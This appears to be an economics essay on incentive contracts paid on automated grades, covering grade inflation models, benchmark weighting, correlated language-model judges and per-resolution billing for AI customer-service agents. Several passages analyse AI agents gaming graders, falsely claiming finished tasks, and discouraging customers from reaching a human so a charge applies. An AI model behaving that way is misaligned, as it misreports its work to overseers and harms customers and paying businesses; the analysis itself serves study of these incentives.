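$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^2}$$

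and the surplus is then half of $\beta^*$.

| Ease of inflating the grade, $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best share | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Real effort | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Grade-only effort | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average grade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surplus | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Surplus if the platform paid the full grade | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | −1.5 |

The first column shows the first best. When $\gamma$ is 1, half of the surplus is lost, partly because the provider does less real work and partly because it wastes effort on the grade. Paying the provider the full grade would eliminate the surplus.

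The average grade is 1 in every column, so a platform that looks only at its grades cannot tell a grader that nobody can game from one where gaming produces 80% of the score. To learn $\gamma$, it has to compare some grades with the true quality of the work.

Now suppose the provider is risk-averse and values uncertain pay at the average minus $r/2$ times the variance, as before. If the random error has variance $\sigma^2$, the surplus falls by $r\beta^2\sigma^2/2$ and the best share becomes

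$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^2+r\sigma^2}$$

Gaming and random error enter this formula in the same way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, noted that if manipulating a measure wastes resources, the amount wasted can be such that the best incentives are exactly the same as with random error.

The platform can reduce random error much more easily than it can reduce grade inflation. Suppose $r\sigma^2 = 1$ and the platform grades each job several times, with independent errors, and pays based on the average grade. Averaging reduces the random error, but the provider only has to inflate the grade once to raise every score.

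| Best share | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grading | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 gradings | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 gradings | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Random error costs nothing, as before, if the provider is indifferent to risk. Gaming still costs just as much.

### Tasks that compete for attention

Inflating a grade is an extreme case of the general problem that arises when someone divides their attention among several tasks and only some are easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was the argument over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

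In their model, an agent chooses an effort for each task, the efforts produce noisy signals, and the principal pays a linear function of the signals. Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. The best rate of pay for the first is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values of effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how fast each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task, and $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other.

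Suppose a platform buys software and can measure whether the code passes its tests, but not whether the next programmer can understand it. Passing tests and readability are each worth 1 per unit, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are 1, and there is no noise. If the two tasks don't affect each other, the best rate of pay for passing tests is 1. If they compete for the programmer's time, with $C_{12} = 0.5$, the best rate is 0.5. If readable code is also worth twice as much as passing tests, the best rate falls to zero, even though the tests measure their own task perfectly. If the tasks are again worth 1 each but help each other, with $C_{12} = -0.5$, the best rate is 1.5, because paying for passed tests also makes the code more readable.

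Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor will willingly work up to some number of hours without extra pay and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. With a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. Even a small bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. If the job is worthless without some care, a fixed fee is best, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

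The result depends on that willingness to work. A freelancer who takes pride in the job may have it, but a company that runs a language model won't, because every token costs it money.

The result also depends on real and grade-only effort having separate costs, as they do in the worked model. Inflating the grade then never displaces real work, and the best share is always positive. Suppose instead that the two draw on the same hours, at a total cost of $(e+m)^2/2$. A risk-neutral provider then puts all of its effort into whichever raises the grade faster. If $\gamma$ is below 1, it does only real work, and the platform can get the first best by paying the full grade. If $\gamma$ is above 1, it only inflates the grade, and the platform should pay nothing for the grade. Under these costs, the platform only needs to keep $\gamma$ below 1.

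Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. One is to restrict the agent's other activities, because removing the reward for a competing task has much the same effect as paying more for the intended one. The other is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't draw effort away from the other tasks. A platform could pay one provider for each patch that passes and another a flat fee for documentation.

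A principal can also choose an agent whose own preferences offset the distortion. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider companies that care about both profit and social impact but can measure profit more easily. Investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because the company can then tie pay strongly to profit without drawing the manager away from impact. Similarly, a website might more safely pay its writers a bonus for attracting readers if they already hate getting facts wrong.

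### Distortion and risk

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that when pay doesn't depend on the principal's objective, even a risk-neutral agent generally lacks first-best incentives. In the version of his model that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, the agent learns something about the situation before acting, but the contract treats all situations alike. The agent therefore works hardest when effort raises the measure most, which may not be when effort is most valuable.

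Suppose a platform has security bugs and cosmetic bugs in equal numbers. A unit of effort on a security bug is worth 1.5 but raises the grade by 0.5, while a unit on a cosmetic bug is worth 0.5 but raises the grade by 1.5. Effort costs half its square, and the provider can see which kind of bug it has. Averaged over the two kinds, a unit of effort raises the grade by as much as it raises the value. Yet a provider paid a share of the grade puts three times as much effort into cosmetic bugs as into security bugs, when it would be best to put three times as much into security bugs. The best share is 0.6, which gives a surplus of 0.225 per job, compared with 0.625 at the first best.

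For a risk-neutral provider with these costs, the fraction of the first-best surplus that the best contract achieves is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\,k_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2\;\sum_i k_i^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of effort of kind $i$ and $k_i$ is how much it raises the grade. It comes to 36% for the two bugs. It is 100% when the grade rewards every kind of effort in proportion to its value, even if it exaggerates all of them tenfold, because the platform can cut the share to a tenth. The worked model gives $1/(1+\gamma^2)$, as before.

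*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any performance measure by its distortion and its risk, and shows how each affects the measure's value in a contract. The fraction above measures distortion, and $r\sigma^2$ captures the cost of risk. Both matter when a platform chooses between two graders. In the worked model, a noisy grader with $r\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives a surplus of 0.25, the same as a noiseless grader with $\gamma = 1$. The noisy grader is the better choice if the platform can afford to run it several times.

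*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to training AI systems, where the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent.

### When providers differ in how well they can game

Stronger incentives also affect who applies. Suppose an honest provider and a gamer do real work equally well, but the honest provider can't inflate the grade and the gamer has $\gamma = 1$. If the platform pays a share of 0.8, the honest provider makes 0.32 before any fee and the gamer makes 0.64. A fee of 0.32 leaves the honest provider with nothing and the gamer with 0.32. The platform earns 0.48 from the honest provider and loses 0.16 on the gamer. If it raised the fee to recover the loss, only the gamer would stay.

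The platform may also use grades to decide whom to admit, for example to a list of approved freelancers. Si and Zhou (2026) show in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* that a more precise test can do harm.

In their model, an applicant of ability $\theta$ makes an effort $e$ at a cost of $e/\theta$, which is lower for more able applicants. The principal sees a score of $e + \varepsilon/\rho$, where a larger $\rho$ means a more precise test, and then approves or rejects the applicant. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant. The effort only raises the score and produces nothing of value, like cramming for an entrance exam. The principal gains by approving good types, loses by approving bad ones, and would reject everyone without a test.

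It is always possible that nobody makes an effort and the principal rejects everyone. If the test is precise enough, there is also a better outcome in which applicants above some ability level try to pass and the rest don't. Si and Zhou prove that in this second outcome, the principal's payoff first rises with precision and eventually falls.

A more precise test makes applicants who make no effort less likely to pass by luck, and applicants who make an effort less likely to fail by bad luck. Both effects strengthen the incentive to make an effort, so some bad types who would have given up now try to pass. When the test is already precise, applicants who make an effort almost always pass and the rest almost always fail, so more precision barely changes either group's chances. But each bad type who decides to try goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval.

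In Si and Zhou's numerical example, ability is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and approving an applicant of ability $\theta$ is worth $\theta - 11$ to the principal. Their formula for an almost exact test implies that everyone with ability above about 7.8 passes. About 45% of approved applicants then have ability below 11, and the principal earns 0.28 per applicant, compared with 0.80 if it could see ability.

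This happens because the principal decides after seeing the scores. Suppose it wants to approve only scores of at least 11. An applicant who scores slightly lower has almost certainly made an effort, and applicants who make an effort are good on average, so the principal is tempted to approve. Applicants expect this, so the standard falls and more bad types find it worthwhile to try. If the principal could commit to a standard of 11, an almost exact test would work very well, because an applicant of ability $\theta$ has a cost of $11/\theta$ to reach 11, which is less than the value of approval only if $\theta$ is above 11. Si and Zhou prove that when the principal commits to its standard, greater precision always helps.

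The harm can also disappear when several applicants compete for one place, because choosing the applicant with the highest score is then the sensible rule both before and after the principal sees the scores. It is also absent from a model where applicants care about their reputation instead of passing a threshold. Every type in that model inflates its score by the same amount, so employers can subtract that amount, and they learn more from a more precise score.

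A platform that posts a bonus for each pass has already committed to what it will pay, so this problem threatens its admission decisions more than its payments. Promising to use a blunter test doesn't help if the platform can secretly use a sharper one. Si and Zhou show that the principal would always choose the sharpest test available, and that applicants would expect this.

A coarser score can partly substitute for commitment. Si and Zhou discuss earlier work by Frankel and Kartik, in which people differ in both quality and ability to game. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about quality. Ball's 2025 model of scoring extends this to people with several measurable features. The receiver does better with a single combined score than with all the features, because the score is too coarse for the receiver to overreact to, which discourages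 manipulation. A platform might show its clients one overall rating for each freelancer instead of every test result.

### Weighting the items in a test

A benchmark becomes an incentive scheme when developers train models to score well on it. Its designer doesn't pay them, but customers and investors reward high scores. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to study how much weight each question should get.

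A laboratory spends effort on activities such as pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, and each activity raises the scores on some questions. The designer publishes a weighted total. If a question's score doesn't depend on work that also improves other questions, its best weight is

$$v = \frac{x\,w}{x + r s}$$

where $w$ is the social value of a better score, $x$ is how cheaply the laboratory can improve it, $s$ is the variance of the score and $r$ is the laboratory's aversion to risk. (This $s$ is unrelated to the true-pass rate.) A question with $w = 1$, $x = 1$ and $rs = 0.25$ gets a weight of 0.8. One with $w = 0.5$, $x = 0.25$ and $rs = 1$ gets only 0.1. Most benchmarks would count the two equally.

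Haupt and colleagues estimated these properties for OLMES, a collection of question sets that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. They estimated social value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Few of the questions tested the activities that workers wanted improved, and the mathematics sets matched those activities especially poorly. Fine-tuning was the most cost-effective way to improve scores on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and pretraining on only 14%. Counting every question equally therefore pushes laboratories towards fine-tuning. Questions written to trick language models had the noisiest scores.

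The figures are rough because the noise estimates come from 410-million-parameter models and the improvability estimates from 4-billion-parameter models, both very small by 2026 standards. Haupt and colleagues also acknowledge that what workers want is only part of social value.

Their model also treats every increase in a score as equally valuable, however the laboratory achieved it. In the worked model with $\gamma = 1$ and no noise, their formula would give the grade a weight of 1 and the surplus would be zero, whereas the best weight is 0.5. To allow for gaming, a designer has to value the effort behind each score, which is much harder to estimate.

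### Tests that the provider can't predict

A developer can also train for the kinds of task in a benchmark and neglect the rest, without seeing the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter in *Strategic Evaluation* (NeurIPS 2026). They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, there are always cases in which the model that is best for the developer is not the best one for society.

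Their remedy is to keep the set private and score the model on a task drawn from it at random. The developer then trains for the tasks it thinks the evaluator might have. If it has a wide view of what matters and believes that the evaluator does too, it will even train for tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is at most

$$4B \cdot TV$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and $TV$ is the total variation distance between the tasks' true importance and the developer's beliefs about the test. Society can never lose more than $B$, so the guarantee is only informative if that distance is below a quarter.

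The evaluator needs to keep its set of tasks secret, because if a risk-neutral developer knew exactly which tasks were in it, drawing one at random would give the developer the same incentive as publishing the average over all of them.

A score based on a single task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to use more. If it draws $k$ tasks in each round, the variance of the score falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$, but the developer sees $k$ more tasks every time. Truong and colleagues consider a developer who knows every task and starts with accurate beliefs about how much each one matters. After $t$ rounds, the loss is at most

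$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that exist. This bound is below $B$ only until the developer has seen a third as many tasks as there are. With 3,000 tasks and 50 drawn each week, it is informative for 20 weeks. Drawing 10 a week extends this to 100 weeks, but the typical random error in the score more than doubles.

New questions from the same distribution don't solve the problem, because the developer is learning the distribution. The evaluator has to keep adding tasks it had missed. Truong and colleagues prove that if it can do so continually, the developer's incentives eventually match society's interests again. For a platform that tests patches, this means adding tests for faults that customers later report, as well as new tests for the faults it already tests for.

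### Several checks with the same blind spots

A platform can also make gaming harder by using several checks at once. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) considers an AI agent that claims to have finished a task. If the checks catch false claims independently, the share of all claims that are false and go undetected is at most the product of the checks' miss rates. Three such checks that each miss 30% of false claims would together miss $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of them.

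That is a share of all claims, and the share of accepted claims that are false can be much higher. If 90% of a provider's claims are false, those three checks let through 2.4 false claims for every 10 true ones, so about a fifth of the accepted claims are false.

Su's evidence comes mostly from simulations and doesn't test the product formula. Removing the review based on several measures raised the simulated rate of false claims only from 11.5% to 11.7%. Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models on 60 tasks whose answers a program could check, and the models almost never claimed a success they hadn't achieved. The tasks were short and the models weren't paid, so the trials are weak evidence about longer jobs where a provider's pay is at stake.

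The formula assumes that the checks fail independently. Su notes that this assumption breaks down if the agent can influence which check it faces. It also breaks down if the checks make the same mistakes, as language models do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine language models with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Half of the mistakes on those items were false reports of a contradiction.

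The usual way to summarise such overlap is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single judge. But with an average correlation of 0.36, as in that study, no number of judges would ever be worth more than 2.8 independent ones.

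In the worked model with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $r\sigma^2 = 1$, nine independent gradings would raise the best share from 0.44 to 0.73. Nine gradings equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones would raise it to 0.59.

These correlations describe judges' mistakes on ordinary items that were not designed to mislead them. A provider whose pay depended on the panel would have a reason to look for the kinds of bad work that all nine judges pass. The share of bad work that passed could then be well above 5%, and adding a tenth judge that misses the same errors would not reduce it.

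## Systems that pay on an automated grade

Researchers have proposed payment systems that combine a menu of contracts that screens for hidden ability with an AI model that grades the work. Companies that sell AI customer service now charge only for conversations that pass an automated test. The researchers mostly assume that the grader is accurate, while the companies have to decide who pays when it isn't.

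### A menu for user posts

Wen, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *LMM-Incentive*, designed a scheme for online platforms that reward users for posting content. The scheme is meant to stop users from collecting rewards for careless posts, for instance by forming groups that vote for one another. It offers users a menu of contracts to deal with hidden type. To deal with hidden effort, it uses a large multimodal model (an AI model that handles images as well as text) to score each post.

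A user's type is a reputation $\phi$ that the platform can't observe exactly. Each item on the menu pairs a quality $Q$ with a reward $R$, and a user of type $\phi$ who takes the item meant for type $\hat\phi$ gets

$$f\phi R(\hat\phi) - \kappa\, Q(\hat\phi)$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of a unit of quality and $f$ is a fixed weight, unrelated to the false-pass rate. Users with better reputations value a reward more, which has the same effect as making quality cheaper for them. The menu must meet the usual participation and incentive constraints.

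These constraints include neither a choice of effort nor a grading error. A user can choose the wrong item, but is then assumed to deliver the quality specified for it. Wen and colleagues rely on the grader to deal with hidden effort, and they expect it to measure quality precisely. If it did, the omission would be harmless, because the platform could refuse to pay for anything below the promised quality.

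Small scoring errors can break such a menu. Suppose $f = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$, users have reputations of 5 or 10, and the platform wants qualities of 5 and 10 from them, respectively. The lowest rewards that satisfy the constraints are 2 and 3. Now suppose the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the platform pays only when the score reaches the promised quality. Users will aim above the target to be safe.

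| | Item for reputation 5 | Item for reputation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality promised | 5 | 10 |
| Reward | 2 | 3 |
| Best quality for a user with reputation 10 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| That user's gain | 5.71 | 5.34 |

The user with reputation 10 takes the wrong item. The user with reputation 5 would lose at least 3.55 by trying to meet even the lower target, and so does nothing. The platform gets qualities of 6.7 and 0 instead of the 10 and 5 it wanted.

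The quadratic contracts that Caillaud and colleagues studied would fix the problem in this example. If the platform pays $0.6g - 0.02g^2 - 0.48$ for a score of $g$, the two types aim for exactly 5 and 10. This costs the platform more, because the better users now receive 3.5 on average instead of 3, and the contract has to allow small fines for very low scores.

Wen and colleagues' incentive constraints require quality to rise with reputation, because users' preferences satisfy single crossing. The paper doesn't impose this as a separate requirement, since reputable users sometimes post poor work by accident. But if the grader scores reputable users' posts lower than the others', no set of rewards satisfies the constraints, even if the grader is perfect.

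### Learning the rewards

In this scheme, the platform takes the scored qualities as given and chooses only the rewards. Wen and colleagues train a program to do this with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a decision rule in small steps towards choices that have scored well. Their version has several small "expert" networks and another that selects which experts to use. The program takes the qualities, the cost of quality, the reputations and how common each one is as input, and outputs a reward for each type. Its training score is the platform's expected gain if the rewards satisfy the constraints and zero if they don't.

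The simulations have only two types, and there the platform doesn't need a learning program. When quality rises with reputation, the cheapest rewards for a low type $L$ and a high type $H$ are

$$R_L = \frac{\kappa Q_L}{f\phi_L}, \qquad R_H = R_L + \frac{\kappa\,(Q_H - Q_L)}{f\phi_H}$$

The program already receives everything in these formulas except $f$, which is fixed in advance. With more types, the platform can apply the second formula again at each step up.

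In tests, the new method scored 21.75 on average and ordinary proximal policy optimisation scored 20.63, but both had a spread of about 16, so the difference means little. Menus with random rewards scored −10.32. A scheme that ignored types scored 0, which is also the training score of any menu that breaks the constraints, so this baseline may be no evidence of how well a single contract would work.

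Simulated users could not shirk because the model doesn't let them choose how much effort to make. Wen and colleagues trained the program with a simulated grader, which a real model such as GPT-5 could later replace. They ran the payment code in Remix, a development tool for the Ethereum blockchain. The code lets only the owner release rewards and prevents the owner from paying anyone twice, but its listed safeguards don't include a way for users to challenge their scores.

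### Whether better signals always help

In *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, Zhang (2025) argues in general terms that accurate AI signals reduce both adverse selection and moral hazard. The employer sees one signal of the worker's type and another of the worker's effort, each equal to the true value plus random error. Both sides are risk-neutral, the errors are independent, everyone knows their variance, and in the basic model the worker can't influence the signals.

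Zhang derives two results. If the employer's initial uncertainty about type has variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the type signal's error has variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, the remaining uncertainty is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2\,\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

which falls as the signal improves. Similarly, if pay rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of the effort signal, its variance is $\alpha^2$ times the error variance, so a better signal makes pay steadier.

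The paper also states that better signals raise total welfare and reduce rents, but it derives neither result, and neither follows from the model as written. Random error doesn't affect a risk-neutral worker's effort under linear pay, so a more accurate effort signal changes neither effort nor welfare.

Rents needn't depend on the accuracy of the type signal either. Suppose workers are either able or less able, and the signal is right only 60% of the time. The employer could add a bet to the contract for less able workers that pays the worker 100 if the signal says "less able" and costs the worker 150 if it says "able". A less able worker breaks even on the bet, since $0.6 \times 100 = 0.4 \times 150$. An able worker posing as less able loses 50 on average, so the bet cancels any gain from lying of up to 50.

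Few real workers could sign that contract. With a signal that is right 90% of the time, the employer could deter workers just as strongly with a possible loss of only 56. This difference would matter if workers were risk-averse or had limited liability, but Zhang's model includes neither, though the paper acknowledges risk neutrality as a limitation.

It also argues that manipulation becomes less attractive as the signals become more precise. But a worker who can inflate the effort signal by one unit gains $\alpha$ however precise the signal is. Zhang shows that penalties can deter this if they are large enough and the employer detects manipulation often enough.

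The simulation results are mixed for employers. The table shows the averages when simulated workers of each ability face contracts with and without AI signals.

| Worker's ability | Effort without AI | Effort with AI | Employer's profit without AI | Employer's profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Low | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

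Zhang writes that both workers and employers gained, but the employer's profit from high- and medium-ability workers fell. With these figures, an employer would gain overall only if about four fifths or more of its workers had low ability. In a second, multi-period simulation, AI signals raised effort by 7% to 10% in competitive markets. In monopolies, which are closer to the case of a single dominant platform, high-ability workers' effort fell by 1.4%.

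### Paying per resolved conversation

Outcome-based pricing has spread fastest in customer service, where AI companies (the providers) sell businesses (the buyers) agents that answer customers' questions. The provider, not the buyer, writes the contract and runs the grader.

Zendesk's test, 72 hours of silence followed by a language model's approval, is one of several now in use. Intercom's terms for its agent Fin, described in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, don't require a language model's approval. If Fin answers and the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom bills the business for a resolution, even if the customer left out of frustration.

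| Service | Price per resolution | What counts | What avoids or cancels the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 | 72 hours of silence, then a language model approves the transcript | The model rejects the transcript, or a human takes over |
| Intercom Fin | $0.99 | The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more | The customer returns to the same conversation for help |
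| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | The agent resolves the issue without a human | The customer asks for a human or leaves unhappy |
| HubSpot Customer Agent | $0.50 | The conversation ends without a human, usually after a quiet period | A human takes over |

Intercom's price comes from its own page, and Salesforce's comes from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*. Zendesk tells clients to ask its sales staff for prices, so its figures come from The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, a commentary that relies on outside analyses. The same commentary reports HubSpot's price, which in April 2026 replaced a charge of $1 per conversation.

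Salesforce's rule is the most generous on paper. Martin, in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*, quotes the company's promise not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". To keep that promise, Salesforce has to tell whether a customer who stops replying is satisfied or unhappy, and The Pricing Conundrum doubts that an automated check can do this.

TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reported that Zendesk would verify each resolution independently with a dedicated evaluation model. That model may be separate from the one that answers customers, but both belong to Zendesk, which also sends the bill.

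Intercom doesn't bill when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. But it does bill when a customer asks for a person, Fin has been set to collect some details first, and the customer then stops replying. It may also bill when an employee steps into the conversation. Intercom staff wrongly told clients at an event that this would prevent the charge, and corrected the mistake in a forum thread titled *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

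Fin also handles sales enquiries. The client sets the criteria for a promising prospect, and Fin decides who meets them. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin accepts a prospect and $0.99 when it rejects one, so Intercom earns $9 more if Fin accepts a doubtful case.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent handles 1,000 conversations and solves the problem in 600. Thirty of those 600 customers ask for a human anyway. The other 400 problems go unsolved, and 250 of those customers ask for a human while 150 give up silently. The price is $0.99 per billed conversation. In the middle column of the table, the vendor bills every conversation in which the customer doesn't ask for a human. In the last column, a model reads the transcripts and rejects two thirds of the silent failures, but also 10% of the genuine successes.

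| | Silence alone | Silence and a transcript check |
|---|---|---|
| Solved conversations billed | 570 | 513 |
| Unsolved conversations billed | 150 | 50 |
| Total bill | $713 | $557 |
| True-pass rate | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| False-pass rate | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Price × (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) | $0.57 | $0.72 |

The last row shows the provider's average earnings from solving one more problem, which the check raises by a quarter. The check also costs the provider $155 per 1,000 conversations, because it removes charges for more failures than the business noticed and stops some payments the provider had earned. A provider will add such a check only if competition or its reputation makes up for the loss.

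After a false pass, the business pays $0.99 for nothing. It may also lose the customer, which would be a larger loss, and under these contracts the provider never compensates it for that. A false fail costs the provider its fee and the money it spent running the model, while the business gets a solved problem free.

Billing on silence also rewards the provider for discouraging customers from seeking human help. When a customer is about to ask for a human, the provider earns $0.94 on average if the agent solves the problem, but the full $0.99 if the agent makes human help so hard to find that the customer gives up. With the transcript check, the provider earns $0.85 for solving the problem and $0.33 for discouraging the customer. The business can protect itself by controlling when the agent hands over to a person, and Sher recommends rules that trigger a handover when customers become frustrated.

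### Objecting to a charge

Customers can reverse some charges without knowing it. Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, but not if the customer telephones or starts a new conversation instead. Zendesk waits 72 hours before it counts a resolution, and its articles on the new tiers don't mention reversing the charge if the customer returns after that. The charge could therefore stand if a customer comes back a week later because a refund hasn't arrived.

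The business itself can check the grades but has little formal means of appeal. Zendesk shows which tier it gave each conversation and why, and Zendesk (2026) added a table of the individual resolutions behind each client's usage. Intercom also lets clients open every conversation it billed. Neither company's billing pages give a deadline or procedure for contesting a charge.

Few businesses would contest charges one at a time. If a fifth of charges are wrong, reading a transcript recovers about $0.20 on average, while three minutes of an employee's time at $20 an hour costs $1. Reading a random sample makes more sense. With 100 transcripts, the business could estimate the error rate to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to notice a bad grader and renegotiate or leave.

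A buyer shouldn't rely on the provider's headline success rate. In May 2026, Zendesk changed its automated resolution rate to include "contained" resolutions, which it doesn't bill for because no check confirmed them. If 40 of every 100 conversations are verified resolutions and another 20 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in the service.

These contracts are simpler than most of the theory would suggest. Each pays a fixed amount for a pass and nothing for a fail, and none offers a menu of bonuses to sort providers by ability. Gottlieb and Moreira's result supports this design when providers can't be fined. Salesforce offers other ways to buy its agents, including a charge per action and a monthly fee per user, but those options sort buyers rather than providers.

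### When pay should follow outcomes

Consulting firms are also moving towards paying for results, though less completely. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use a moral-hazard model to predict how far they will go. A risk-averse consultant makes an unseen effort $e$, and the client sees two noisy signals of it, an outcome $y$ and a report of the hours or other inputs $t$:

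$$y = e + \eta + \varepsilon_m, \qquad t = e + \varepsilon_c$$

The term $\varepsilon_m$ is the error in measuring the outcome, and $\eta$ captures everything else that affects the outcome, such as market conditions or the client's decisions. Pay is a fixed amount plus a weight on each signal. In the best contract, the weights are inversely proportional to the signals' variances, so the ratio of the outcome weight to the input weight is $\sigma_c^2/\sigma_y^2$, where $\sigma_y^2 = \sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_m^2$.

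AI changes these variances in two ways. When consultants use AI behind the scenes, the hours they report reveal less about their effort, so $\sigma_c^2$ rises. When they install an AI agent in the client's own systems, the agent records its results continuously, so $\sigma_m^2$ falls. Better records do nothing about $\eta$. Even with perfect measurement, the outcome's share of the total incentive can't exceed

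$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

For example, suppose each unit of effort is worth 1, the product of risk aversion and the cost of effort is 1, and all three variances start at 1.

| | At first | Perfect measurement | Perfect measurement, hours less informative ($\sigma_c^2 = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the outcome | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Weight on hours | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
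| Total incentive | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Better measurement and less informative hours both shift pay towards outcomes, but the first strengthens the total incentive and the second weakens it. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect contracts that mix a base fee with outcome-linked pay to last wherever the client can't separate the consultant's contribution from other causes. They advise such clients to spend on controlled rollouts and comparison groups before spending on more data collection.

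This fits the difference between the two industries. When an AI agent answers a customer alone, it is fairly clear that the agent produced the result, so a price per resolution is feasible. But a strategy consultant's advice takes effect through other people's decisions over several years. McKinsey said in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from outcome-based pricing, so most of its fees came from other arrangements.

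The model is less suited to customer-service contracts because its errors are random, whereas silence is a biased grade that the provider can also game. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos mention that people may start to influence the records once pay depends on them, but the model leaves this out.

Their evidence is public information about a few firms, including extended cases on Salesforce and the software company Palantir. They describe the match with their predictions as plausible support, not a test. The Palantir case is the weaker of the two because most of Palantir's newer pricing is for subscriptions and computing use, and a company that simply wanted to cover its running costs would price the same way.

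### Evidence from paid workers

In most of the evidence on these contracts, no real provider's pay was at stake. Wen and colleagues simulated the people, as did Zhang. Saig and colleagues used benchmark scores to calculate what a profit-seeking seller of language models would do. The commercial contracts do pay real companies, but their published terms include no comparison with the same service at a flat fee. Salesforce, for instance, reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, but that figure alone can't show whether paying per resolution improves the agent's performance.

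Liu, Cai and colleagues offered everyone in their golden-question experiment a bonus, so they couldn't measure its effect on effort.

A platform could measure that effect by randomly offering some providers a flat fee and others a bonus for passing. It would need to judge quality without using the grader that sets the pay. If providers gamed grader A as in the earlier example, comparing only grades would show a gain of 20 percentage points even though the bonus had not improved quality.

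The number of jobs such an experiment needs depends mostly on how much the work can improve with effort. If the bonus raised the share of good work from 50% to 90%, about 17 independently checked jobs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it raised the share from 80% to 85%, each group would need about 900. At $5 per independent check, the larger experiment would cost $9,000 on top of the providers' pay. A busy platform could probably afford that, but a small one couldn't.
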